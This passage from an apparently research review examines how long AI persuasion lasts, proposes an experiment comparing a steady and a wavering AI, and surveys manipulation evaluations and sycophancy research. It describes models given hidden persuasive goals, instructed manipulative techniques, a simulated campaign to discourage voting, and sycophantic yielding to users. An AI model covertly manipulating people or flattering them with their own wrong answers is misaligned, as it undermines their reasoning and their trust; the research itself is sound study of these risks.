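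The experiment therefore tests only a small amount of persistence. Moscovici's confederates said "green" 36 times in one sitting, and everyone could see they wouldn't change their answer. A user who reads two short remarks three weeks apart has no reason to think the assistant holds a firm view. The assistant also had little chance to show that it would stick to its view, because it was instructed not to raise the topic more than once in a conversation.

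Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would come up. The third of users with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect was no larger among users with higher predictions. Since even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, this is weak evidence about an assistant that disagrees every day.

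The effect also showed no sign of building up over time. In seven weekly surveys, the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. Each had a standard error of about 0.02, so the surveys could easily have missed a gradual rise to 0.034. Even a visible rise could have come from new remarks rather than from earlier ones taking effect. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Exposure then nearly doubled in three weeks.

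A survey some time after the remarks had stopped would have separated these explanations. Velez and colleagues had planned one for four weeks after the experiment ended, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Cancelling it makes sense if influence can only fade, but conversion theory predicts that a small early effect can come before a larger one, and the cancelled survey was the one that could have tested this. It would also have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

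Part of the tenfold gap between the two effects may come from timing. People in the single-conversation group answered immediately after their chat, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. The estimated effect of the hidden instruction was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This pattern is consistent with the effect fading, but people chose when to discuss money or jobs, so those with recent openings may have differed from the rest in other ways.

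The experiment also offers some evidence on whether people discount an AI's dissent when they can explain it away. People rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on whether the conversation felt biased. It still moved them about ten times as far as the hidden instruction did. Recognizing that an AI is trying to persuade them evidently doesn't stop people from being persuaded, at least for the next few minutes. Whether it makes the change wear off sooner is unknown because the survey was cancelled.

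### How quickly the influence fades

The most detailed record of how AI influence fades comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. For just over a week, they paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the assistant. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The first group ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the second. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, and was 0.03 after about nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero.

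The shifts in opinion on the pilot's five questions faded at different rates. People who had talked to the one-sided assistant became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and roughly half of that shift remained eight weeks later. Another question asked whether to ban children under 16 from social media, which the assistant had not been instructed to discuss. This question is the pilot's closest measure of indirect change, and answers to it never shifted significantly. If the conversations had produced the kind of indirect change found with human minorities, these answers should have shifted at least as much as answers to the other questions. However, the ban is obviously linked to the topic of the conversations, and people who notice such a link may guard their answers.

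Political conversations with AI show similar fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. One month after the first of three experiments, they recontacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% or 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on the version of the chat. Most of the effect had faded, though they describe what remained as durable change.

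The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched people with an AI, a member of the public, an elite competitive debater or a professional canvasser, without telling them whether they were talking to a machine. Most conversations about policy lasted around 14 minutes. The AI models shifted people's views more than every group of humans did, including debaters who had won world championships.

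In September 2026, between five and ten months after these conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. At the time, the AI raised much more money than the canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

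| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, with a one-sided assistant | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Political issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Social media, with a one-sided assistant | About 9 weeks | 16% |
| UK policies, with several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| UK policies, with human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

These figures come from different topics and populations, so they don't form a single curve, but they agree fairly well. In the pilot, 36% of the effect remained after five weeks, close to the one-month figure for GPT-4o. The difference between 14% and 5% in the last two rows is less certain, because the human persuaders' later effect could plausibly have been as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of their initial effect, and because the researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

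The effect may have faded for several reasons. Some people may have shifted their answers to be agreeable, a form of compliance, and shifted them back after the conversation. Others may have been convinced, then forgotten the facts that convinced them or heard opposing arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the remaining 1.9 points are harder to attribute to politeness, because few people would remember months later what answer a researcher had seemed to want.

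The AI's influence faded no faster than the humans' did, although the researchers had expected it to. They reasoned that long messages arriving instantly leave a reader little time to examine each claim, and that opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. Conversion theory makes a similar prediction, since it attributes lasting change to close examination of the dissenter's position. Either people examined the AI's claims more closely than expected, or the number of claims made up for a lack of thought.

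### Fading, lasting change and a delayed rise

An effect that is still present after a month is often called durable, but three different patterns can produce it. Let E(t) be the average opinion of people who talked to the persuasive AI minus the average opinion of a comparison group, measured at time t and counted as positive when it is toward the AI's side. Then:

- the influence **fades** if E(t) is smaller than E(0),
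- it **lasts** if E(t) is about the same as E(0),
- it **rises later** if E(t) is larger than E(0).

The clearest sign of delayed conversion would be an E(0) near zero followed by a larger E(t). Researchers have to test the difference E(t) − E(0) directly, because E(t) is also above zero in the first two cases.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim to have found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments grew over time. In a laboratory in Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Instead of discussing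 the other four acts, they chatted with it about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated all eight acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chat and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, because its standardized size was larger at the second measurement. But in their tests, the immediate and later ratings did not differ significantly in either case (p = .691 for leniency and p > .999 for strictness).

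The comparison acts make the rise look even weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, ratings fell by 0.17 both for the acts people had discussed with the lenient chatbot and for the acts they hadn't. By this measure E(t) was the same as E(0), and the further drop was a general drift unrelated to the chatbot. Although the sample was small, Teng and colleagues' results are good evidence that a change can last for two weeks, but little evidence that it grows.

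People also rated how severely to punish each act. The chatbot had no instruction to influence these ratings, so they are a reasonable test of indirect change, but the results were inconsistent. An overall measure of change showed a small effect right after the chat that had disappeared two weeks later. But where the chatbot had argued for strictness, people wanted harsher punishment only at the follow-up (p = .039). Taken alone, this is what delayed indirect change would look like, but it is one of several results, it comes from at most 26 people, and the overall measure showed the opposite pattern.

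*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 400 people. It tested whether a reflective conversation with an AI could make people more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The conversation increased humility, and the effect was almost identical two weeks later, though the confidence interval includes a loss or gain of about half the effect. Because the conversation was meant to encourage reflection, the experiment can't show what happens after an AI has insisted on an answer that the person rejects.

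Even a real rise would need careful interpretation, because people keep using AI between measurements. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which some patients had chatbot access that expired after their visit. The effect on diagnostic testing was still there three to six months later. That one exposure may have changed what patients asked their doctors for, or they may have gone on to consult other AI tools. If people ask a second chatbot about something the first one told them, the second one's answers could make the first one's influence appear to grow.

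An average can also hide late changes. Suppose 30 people in 100 agree with an AI out of politeness and soon return to their old view, while five others reject the AI's view at first and adopt it a month later. The average will show only that the AI's effect faded. Researchers could measure the share of people who moved toward the AI's view only at the later measurement, but some people will do that by chance, so the share would need to be higher than in a comparison group that answered the same questions on the same dates.

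### Why these studies don't isolate consistency

These follow-ups can't isolate the effect of consistency, because that would require some persuaders to be less consistent than others, and the persuasive AI always had one side to argue. Velez and colleagues compared it with an assistant that had no instruction about basic income, Teng and colleagues with small talk, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues with human persuaders and a chat about a neutral topic. Comparing an AI that argues with one that doesn't also captures the effect of the arguments themselves, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

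There is fairly strong evidence that AI models persuade largely by supplying facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values, and supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the comparison with human experts, the average number of such claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between types of persuader. When the researchers limited an AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Language that expresses conviction did not explain the AI's advantage.

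Steadiness hardly varied, so these results don't rule out that it matters. But they show how easily the effect of making more arguments could be mistaken for an effect of steadiness. An AI that keeps disagreeing for ten exchanges will usually make more claims than one that gives way after three, so it may persuade more people even if nobody cares whether it wavers. The extra claims may persuade people even when they are inaccurate, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

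Two other experiments come closer, but both measured attitudes only before and after a single conversation. Sasaki and Inaba compared an AI listener that gave way with one that held out. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) varied the stance that an AI took in a spoken conversation. People's opinions shifted even when the AI had no instruction to persuade them, and the size and direction of the shift depended on its stance. But this study compared AIs that started with different stances, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI abandons the stance it had.

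A consistent dissenter would have more time to persuade people over repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italians, who each talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. On-screen cards encouraged participants to challenge the model, and after each session they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. This schedule is close to what a test of a consistent dissenter would need, but the models were told to point out fallacies, not to defend a position, and there was no comparison group. The 770 were also the people who completed every session, out of 2,644 who registered, so those who found the arguing tiresome had probably dropped out.

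Because the conversations are public, other researchers could code how often each model gave way when challenged, and check whether people whose model held firm had lost more conviction by the following week. This would only show a correlation, because a model may hold firm more often when the person's arguments are weak.

### A persuasion evaluation that would isolate consistency

A direct test would give people the same arguments from a steady AI and a wavering one, and then keep measuring. Suppose the question is whether a city's congestion charge reduced traffic. Most people have an opinion, few know the figures, and there is a correct answer. Experimenters would assign people at random to four conditions:

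- **Steady AI:** it disagrees with the person for six exchanges and never changes its answer.
- **Wavering AI:** it presents the same arguments in the same order, but twice says without giving a reason that it now leans toward another answer, and then returns to its first one.
- **Arguments alone:** people read the same arguments on a page, with nobody taking a side.
- **Unrelated chat:** people talk to an AI about something else.

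To keep the arguments equal, the experimenters would write and fact-check them in advance, and let the model add only the sentences that connect them to what the person has said. Both AIs should concede the same minor points, so that the steady one doesn't also seem more rigid. Both should finish on their original answer, so that people don't just remember a different ending. When the wavering AI leans toward the person's answer, it briefly becomes an ally, which could reduce its influence for a reason other than its wavering. In half of the wavering conversations, it should therefore lean toward a third answer, for instance that the charge only moved the traffic elsewhere.

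If an AI keeps changing its mind, it is reasonable to suspect that its arguments are weaker than they sound. The evaluation can't remove this difference between the two AIs, so trusting the steady one more isn't necessarily a mistake. To test whether it is, the evaluation should use many questions and have the AI defend the wrong answer on half of them. If steadiness moves people toward false answers as much as toward true ones, they are trusting it more than they should.

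Some answers need to be public and others private. Half of the participants would state their final answer in the chat, where the AI and two other people could see it. The other half would enter it on a separate page after learning that nobody in the chat would see it. Asking each person for only one kind of answer is better, because someone who has just taken a public position may repeat it in private to avoid contradicting themselves.

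Everyone would also answer a related question that the AI never discusses. The experimenters would use a separate group of people to choose this question before collecting any data. Answers to it should correlate with opinions on the congestion charge, but people should not notice the connection.

Finally, the experimenters would ask all the private questions again after two weeks and after two months. A random group should skip the first round of questions and answer only the later ones, because stating an opinion may make people less likely to change it. People in the unrelated-chat condition would follow the same schedule, so that the experimenters could detect any general drift like the one in Teng and colleagues' ratings.

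The main result would be the steady AI's lead over the wavering one, D(t) = E_steady(t) − E_wavering(t), and how that lead changes:

| Measurement | If steadiness wins only short-lived agreement | If steadiness produces delayed conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Public answer, right after the chat | Steady AI ahead | Little difference |
| Private answer, right after the chat | Small lead at most | Little difference, or a small lead |
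| Related question | Little difference | Steady AI ahead |
| Private answer, two months later | No lead | A larger lead than at first |

A reasonable minimum for an evaluation like this would be several thousand people in the steady and wavering conditions, which is within the range of the larger experiments on AI persuasion. In the social media pilot, roughly 2,500 people answered each survey, and the standard error for the change in the effect over time was about 0.04 standard deviations. That precision would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise or fall of about 0.11 standard deviations. The difference between a steady and a wavering AI may well be smaller, since one open conversation had a total effect of only 0.36.

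### What the laboratories' evaluations measure

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then discussed it for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with a similarly one-sided selection of information.

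The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, and asked people for their belief again after the chat. They then gave people the chance to commit to an action in principle and to commit money. The cards are useful because they show roughly how far one-sided information moves people without a conversation. The behavioural tasks are useful too, because people can change an opinion on a slider without committing to anything. But the model always pursued its goal, so the studies can't separate the effect of persistence from the other effects of a conversation. They also didn't measure people again later.

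One of their findings suggests that developers couldn't fill this gap by reading transcripts. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much the model influenced people. The same could be true of how often a model holds its position when challenged, so a developer who counted this might still not know whether it influences anyone.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Anthropic test in which a model tries to run an influence campaign from start to finish on a simulated social media platform. In one scenario, the goal is to discourage people from voting. The test uses a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model can do. In a later system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the version of Mythos 5.1 with less refusal training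 scored in the range associated with its second tier of harmful manipulation risk. It adds that the targets are simulated and that the evaluation seems to be saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to distinguish between models. Because the targets are simulated, the test cannot measure whether a campaign has changed people's private opinions two months later.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Steady and wavering AI |
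|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the target | 10,101 people | Simulated users | People |
| What varies | The model's instructions, or cards in place of a chat | The campaign's goal | Whether the AI keeps its position |
| Main outcomes | Manipulative techniques, beliefs, commitments | Success of the campaign | Public, private and related answers |
| Last measurement | After the chat | During the simulation | Two months later |

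Both laboratories are mainly looking for deliberate abuse. Google DeepMind (2026) says its threshold for harmful manipulation concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, causing severe harm, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse. If a model becomes stubborn in training and sincerely repeats a wrong answer to everyone who asks, nobody is misusing it. It also isn't manipulative under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, which requires the influence to deliberately bypass or weaken a person's reasoning.

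Adding a delayed retest to such evaluations is difficult for an ethical reason. Akbulut and colleagues ended every session by explaining the experiment in a video and a text, then used a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. A retest two months later would have measured the effect of this explanation along with the effect of the chat. Postponing the explanation would solve this, but would leave some people misled about their health or money for two months. A question about traffic in an unfamiliar city would do less harm, but people may also care less about the answer and so have less reason to keep thinking about an AI that disagreed with them.

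## Models that hold firm and models that revise their answers

Even if steady dissent moves people, they may be wrong to let it. A model's refusal to change its answer is evidence for that answer only if the model is more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Developers can make a model firmer without giving it this tendency, and the usual methods for reducing sycophancy seem to do so fairly often.

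### When firmness is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change their mind:

odds that the answer is right, after = odds before × P(holds | right) / P(holds | wrong)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Using invented numbers, suppose a model holds its answer under a challenge with probability 0.95 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong. Before the challenges, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the answer is right.

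| What the observer sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model survives five independent challenges | About 10 | 81% |
| The model survives one challenge, repeated five times | About 1.6 | 40% |
| A model that always holds survives any number of challenges | 1 | 30% |
| The model gives way to one challenge | About 0.13 | 5% |

The first row raises 0.95/0.60 to the fifth power. This is valid only if the challenges are independent, meaning that once the observer knows whether the answer is right, learning that the model survived one challenge doesn't change the probability that it will survive the next. Objections to five different steps of an argument are fairly close to independent, but asking "are you sure?" five times is not, because whatever got the model through the first question will probably get it through the rest. If it certainly will, the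 five repetitions count as one challenge.

The third row applies to a debater that has to defend an assigned side, and to agents like those in the groups of 24 that were instructed to keep their own wording. It also applies to a model that gives way exactly half the time whether it is right or wrong. Firmness is informative only if a model's probability of holding firm differs between when it is right and when it is wrong, and a very firm or very pliable model may show no such difference.

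In this example, backing down once outweighs holding firm through four challenges. The participants in 1969 who ignored confederates after hearing them say "blue" a third of the time may therefore have been partly justified, although nobody had challenged those confederates.

An ordinary user doesn't know either probability. In a single conversation, a model that sticks to 60% of its wrong answers can look exactly like one that sticks to all of them.

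### What makes models give way

Plain repetition seems to have little effect on current models. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) pools 17,276 conversations with eight models and reports that users who merely repeated themselves got the model to adopt their position 15.0% of the time. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments succeeded slightly less often. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), repeated challenge was the least effective kind of pressure on all three models tested. The two papers rank repetition differently, but both imply that models often keep their answers when users repeat themselves. If a model does so about as often when it is wrong as when it is right, a user who repeats a challenge learns almost nothing about whether the answer is correct.

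In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the kind of question explained far more of the variation in yielding than the model family did, while the user's tactic explained a negligible share. A user who has seen a model stand firm on arithmetic therefore can't assume it will do the same on a policy question. Language also matters. The multilingual study distinguishes true sycophancy, in which a model gives up an answer it is competent to give, from uninformed deference, in which it yields on something it doesn't know. One Qwen model's true sycophancy was concentrated in English, its strongest language.

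A model that gives way only when it doesn't know the answer will hold firm mostly on right answers, so its firmness is a useful sign that it is right, even though it gives way often. Firmness is a weaker sign in a truly sycophantic model, because that model also drops answers it had good grounds for.

A model's own earlier answers may also make it firmer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and then presented them with other positions. Models were generally more influenced by a position when the prompt falsely described it as their own previous judgment. In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer stays in the text it reads before every reply. Some of its later firmness could come from rereading that answer, in which case its responses to even quite different challenges wouldn't be fully independent.

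Some of the other results resemble those from human groups. On a seven-point scale, models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward an argument's position when it was one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. In groups of four agents, the more capable models resisted a majority but gave way when all three other agents opposed them, and one became firmer when a single ally broke the opposing consensus, much like Asch's participants. Wang and Koch chose dilemmas because they have no correct answer, so these results don't show whether the models were right to move. In a small check with factual questions, the effect of distance did not appear, and one model did not move at all.

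### Sycophancy and updating move together

Shapira and colleagues found that a model that resists users may also resist better evidence. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice exam questions along with a claim that a particular option was correct. Sometimes the claim came from the user, and sometimes from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Two models from Anthropic show the pattern most clearly:

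| Who made the claim | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A credible source | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 in the first row, but the second row suggests that it is simply less likely to change its answer. The difference between a credible source and a user was only 6 percentage points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, so the firmer model was not better at telling the two apart.

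Sonnet 5's 98% isn't obviously the better figure, though. On half of the questions, the model had started with the right answer and the claim supported a wrong one, and on the other half the reverse was true. A model that always followed the source would therefore be right on half the questions, as would one that never did, so accuracy doesn't show which figure is better. The case against Opus 5 depends on judging revisions by the support available at the time, since an expert's word should count for more than a stranger's guess.

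Models may also differ in how strongly they favour their first answers, which could explain the pattern without any link between sycophancy and updating. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues compared several remedies for sycophancy within the same model. The remedies were system prompts warning against deferring to the user and, for open models, activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs. Remedies that lowered adoption of the user's claims also lowered adoption of the source's claims. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones.

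They then looked for a common cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using examples of sycophantic answers, they found 1,000 weights in each model, out of billions, that seemed to support the behaviour, and set them to zero. Llama then abandoned 49% of its correct answers when users pushed back, down from 85%, and Qwen abandoned 15%, down from 38%. Performance on most unrelated tasks barely changed, and zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

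The deletion also made both models less responsive to credible sources, including when those sources were correcting a mistake, although the researchers had not used any such corrections to choose the weights. In Llama, it cut the effect of a reliable source's correct answer by about half and the effect of a user's wrong answer by about a third, so it removed more useful updating than sycophancy. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where the reductions were about a quarter and two fifths, respectively. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only examples of updating from reliable sources, roughly a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and updating from reliable sources depend only partly on the same weights.

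Another test helps distinguish compliance from conversion. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A person who agrees just to be agreeable should answer differently in private. The models followed the user's false claim about equally often in both cases, even though separate checks showed that they could use the information about who would see the answer. This doesn't establish that the models changed anything like a belief, but it is evidence against explaining their deference as a performance for the user.

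Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, reached a similar conclusion by training models. They tested four small open models in two-turn conversations. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, the next message included a note with evidence for the right answer. Before training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after seeing the evidence. They were less likely to accept the same note when it began with "I think", as though it were the user's opinion. This suggests they didn't simply favour whatever a user said, though "I think" also makes a note sound less certain.

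Training the models to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, it also reduced updating on at least one of the two versions of the note. Some of these losses were only a point or two, but on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B became 33 points less likely to yield and about 50 points less likely to correct itself. Training for updating alone could increase both behaviours. On maths problems, it made the same model 15 points more likely to accept a correction and 12 points more likely to abandon a right answer.

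All four exceptions came from Qwen3-8B, which initially yielded least. Training it to resist pressure made it yield more on every dataset.

None of these figures gives the likelihood ratio for firmness. To measure it, researchers would have to challenge right and wrong answers in the same way and compare how often the model keeps each. Ma and colleagues put pressure only on right answers and supplied evidence only for wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues had a user cast doubt on both. In Llama, the doubt lowered the log-odds of an answer (a measure of how strongly the model favours it) by 1.59 for wrong answers and 3.33 for right ones. Right answers probably started with higher log-odds, so Llama didn't necessarily abandon them more often. Still, the larger drop is a reason not to assume that models hold right answers more firmly than wrong ones.

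### The case for firmness and the case for revision

People usually ask a model a factual question because they don't know the answer. If the model adopts whatever they seem to believe, they get their own guess back with what looks like independent support, and may be worse off than if they had never asked. People who are confident and wrong are likely to push hardest, so a model that gives in easily helps them least. Holding firm prevents this, and can do so with little loss of accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and users' objections carry no information, keeping every answer leaves it right 90% of the time, while giving way can only lower its accuracy on average.

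But users' objections sometimes carry information. A doctor may have a test result that the model hasn't seen, and an engineer may be looking at the log file. A model that never revises its answers ignores these corrections and stays wrong in the other 10% of cases. Its firmness also stops being evidence that it is right, because it would keep its answer either way. Users may not notice this, so the model could keep whatever persuasive force consistency has, even though its consistency no longer gives them a reason to be persuaded.

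The two aims are compatible in principle, because a model can ignore insistence and still respond to evidence. But a model that ignores insistence completely will keep its wrong answers as reliably as its right ones, so the user can't tell whether an answer is right from the model's keeping it under insistence (the likelihood ratio is 1). The model should behave this way unless the user's question prompts it to check its work. To learn something from the model's firmness, the user has to raise a real objection, one that should be harder to answer if the model is wrong.

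Models are poor at telling real objections from empty ones. Shapira and colleagues also had users attach an empty reason to a wrong answer, such as "the wording rules out the other choices". Qwen gave up 72% of its right answers when the user gave an empty reason, compared with 38% when the user pushed back without one. For Llama, the figures were 90% and 85%. A system prompt telling the models to be assertive made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen slightly worse. So an observer who sees a model give way to an argument can't conclude that the argument was good.

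### Attempts to separate pressure from evidence

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to tell models not to be sycophantic, but this can easily go wrong. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that the instruction made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed with users more often than they had without it. Dissent caused by the instruction, rather than by anything about the question, carries little information about who is right. It also gives users a good reason to attribute an AI's disagreement to its programming.

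Instructions work better when they mention both pressure and evidence. Using a benchmark called CoPE-Bench, He and colleagues measured sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions. In its hardest condition, as in the treaty example, the user's claim and a document contradict both the model and each other. When the claim and the document arrived after the model had answered, Qwen3.8-27B followed the document 31% of the time. A system prompt explaining the difference between supplied information and unsupported claims raised this to 61%. Part of the problem may therefore be that the model hasn't been told what it should count as evidence.

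He and colleagues went further with a method called SPAE, which involves no training. The model first reads the prompt and quotes the parts that are user pressure and the parts that are relevant information. When it then answers, the software reduces the attention the model gives to the first set of words and increases the attention it gives to the second. The results for Qwen3.5-9B, in a single prompt, show how other methods improve one behaviour at the expense of the other:

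| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the document |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the prompt before answering | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Giving the document more weight during answering | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 60.2% |

The filter would have looked good if only sycophancy had been measured. SPAE reduced both sycophancy and stubbornness, but it reduced sycophancy much more. When the user's claim and the document competed in the same prompt, SPAE raised the share of answers that followed the document from 44.0% to 58.2% and lowered the share that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. In the remaining cases, roughly a third with or without SPAE, the model kept its original answer or gave some other one. Some of these answers are not faults that need fixing, because the documents contradict the facts by design.

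Training has only partly taught models to keep right answers while correcting wrong ones. Ma and colleagues trained their models on examples of both, which helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations the two behaviours still didn't improve together. The neurons most involved in yielding and in updating also overlapped heavily, with 32 to 45 of the top 50 in common on one dataset. When the researchers steered the models after removing what the two behaviours' internal directions had in common, the number of settings that increased updating without increasing yielding rose from five to ten, out of 36.

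Other researchers have changed what the training rewards. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) argues that a single reward score can't distinguish a model that caves in to pressure from one that ignores the evidence it is given. The paper splits the score into five parts, including resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the supplied context and factual correctness. The training examples pair prompts with and without pressure, and prompts with evidence on opposite sides. On a separate test of sycophancy, the trained models yielded up to 17 points less to a kind of pressure absent from their training. This is encouraging evidence that the resistance generalizes, although 17 points was the best result, not the typical one.

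A model that resists pressure and accepts evidence can still accept evidence from a bad source. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) therefore also requires the model to reject claims from sources the prompt describes as unreliable. The paper cites earlier work in which models gave a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability, and reports that its training method reversed this preference. However, the prompt has to state how reliable the source is, and few real documents come with an accuracy rate. In a debate, both sides would have a reason to overstate the reliability of their own sources.

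Shapira and colleagues still describe separating sycophancy from useful updating as an open goal. Results since Ma and colleagues' August paper suggest that it is achievable on short questions where the experimenters have labelled what is pressure and what is evidence. It is harder in longer arguments, where a user's insistence and reasons are mixed in the same sentence, and these are closer to what a debate judge would see.

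### How people respond to an AI's confidence

Models usually express confidence in words, whether or not anyone has challenged them. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how such wording affects people. In a preregistered experiment, 304 people in the United States rated factual claims and opinions, read one message from an AI about each, and rated them again. The messages varied in detail and in confidence, from hedges such as "might" to phrases such as "undoubtedly".

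Detailed messages of medium confidence moved beliefs most. On a 100-point scale, people shifted toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after low-confidence messages, 15.6 after medium and 13.2 after high. People were also significantly more likely to change sides after medium-confidence messages than after low-confidence ones, but high and low confidence did not differ significantly on this measure. More detail increased both the size of the shift and the likelihood of changing sides.

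"Medium" is a slightly misleading name, because these messages stated the answer plainly, without hedges or emphasis. So the result is poor evidence that people prefer an AI that admits uncertainty, and better evidence that "undoubtedly" adds nothing to a plain statement. Wu and colleagues compared each level with low confidence but didn't report a direct test of medium against high, so the emphasis may not have done any harm. Still, the pattern resembles Mugny's finding that "absolutely" persuaded people less than "rather".

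Each message was also a single statement that nobody challenged, so the experiment tested how people respond to an AI that sounds confident, not to one that holds firm when challenged. People's accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63% to 80%, but the AI was always right about those claims, so we can't tell whether people would have resisted a detailed, plainly worded mistake.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) studied longer exchanges and found that the AI changed its position more than the people did. They gave each of 266 people a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to put GPS trackers on their children. Some read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes arguing with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposite side. In one version, the chatbot also had personal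 information about them.

| | Change in people's opinions | Change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None possible |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These are average changes in either direction on a five-point scale. People who talked to a chatbot did not change significantly more than people who read a statement. When asked for its opinion at the end, the model had usually moved toward the middle. In 89 of the 166 chatbot conversations, the gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did. People noticed the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

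It is hard to say whether the model was too easily persuaded. It was told what opinion to hold, so when it moved toward the middle, it may have been drifting out of a role and back to its usual answer. Emotional appeals and personal stories seemed to shift it about as often as logical arguments, around 40% of the time. That would be a weakness if the shifts were real, but some may have been little more than politeness, because the labelling software counted a reply that began "I understand the concern" as a shift. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Opus 5's resistance to users suggests that some newer models would move less.

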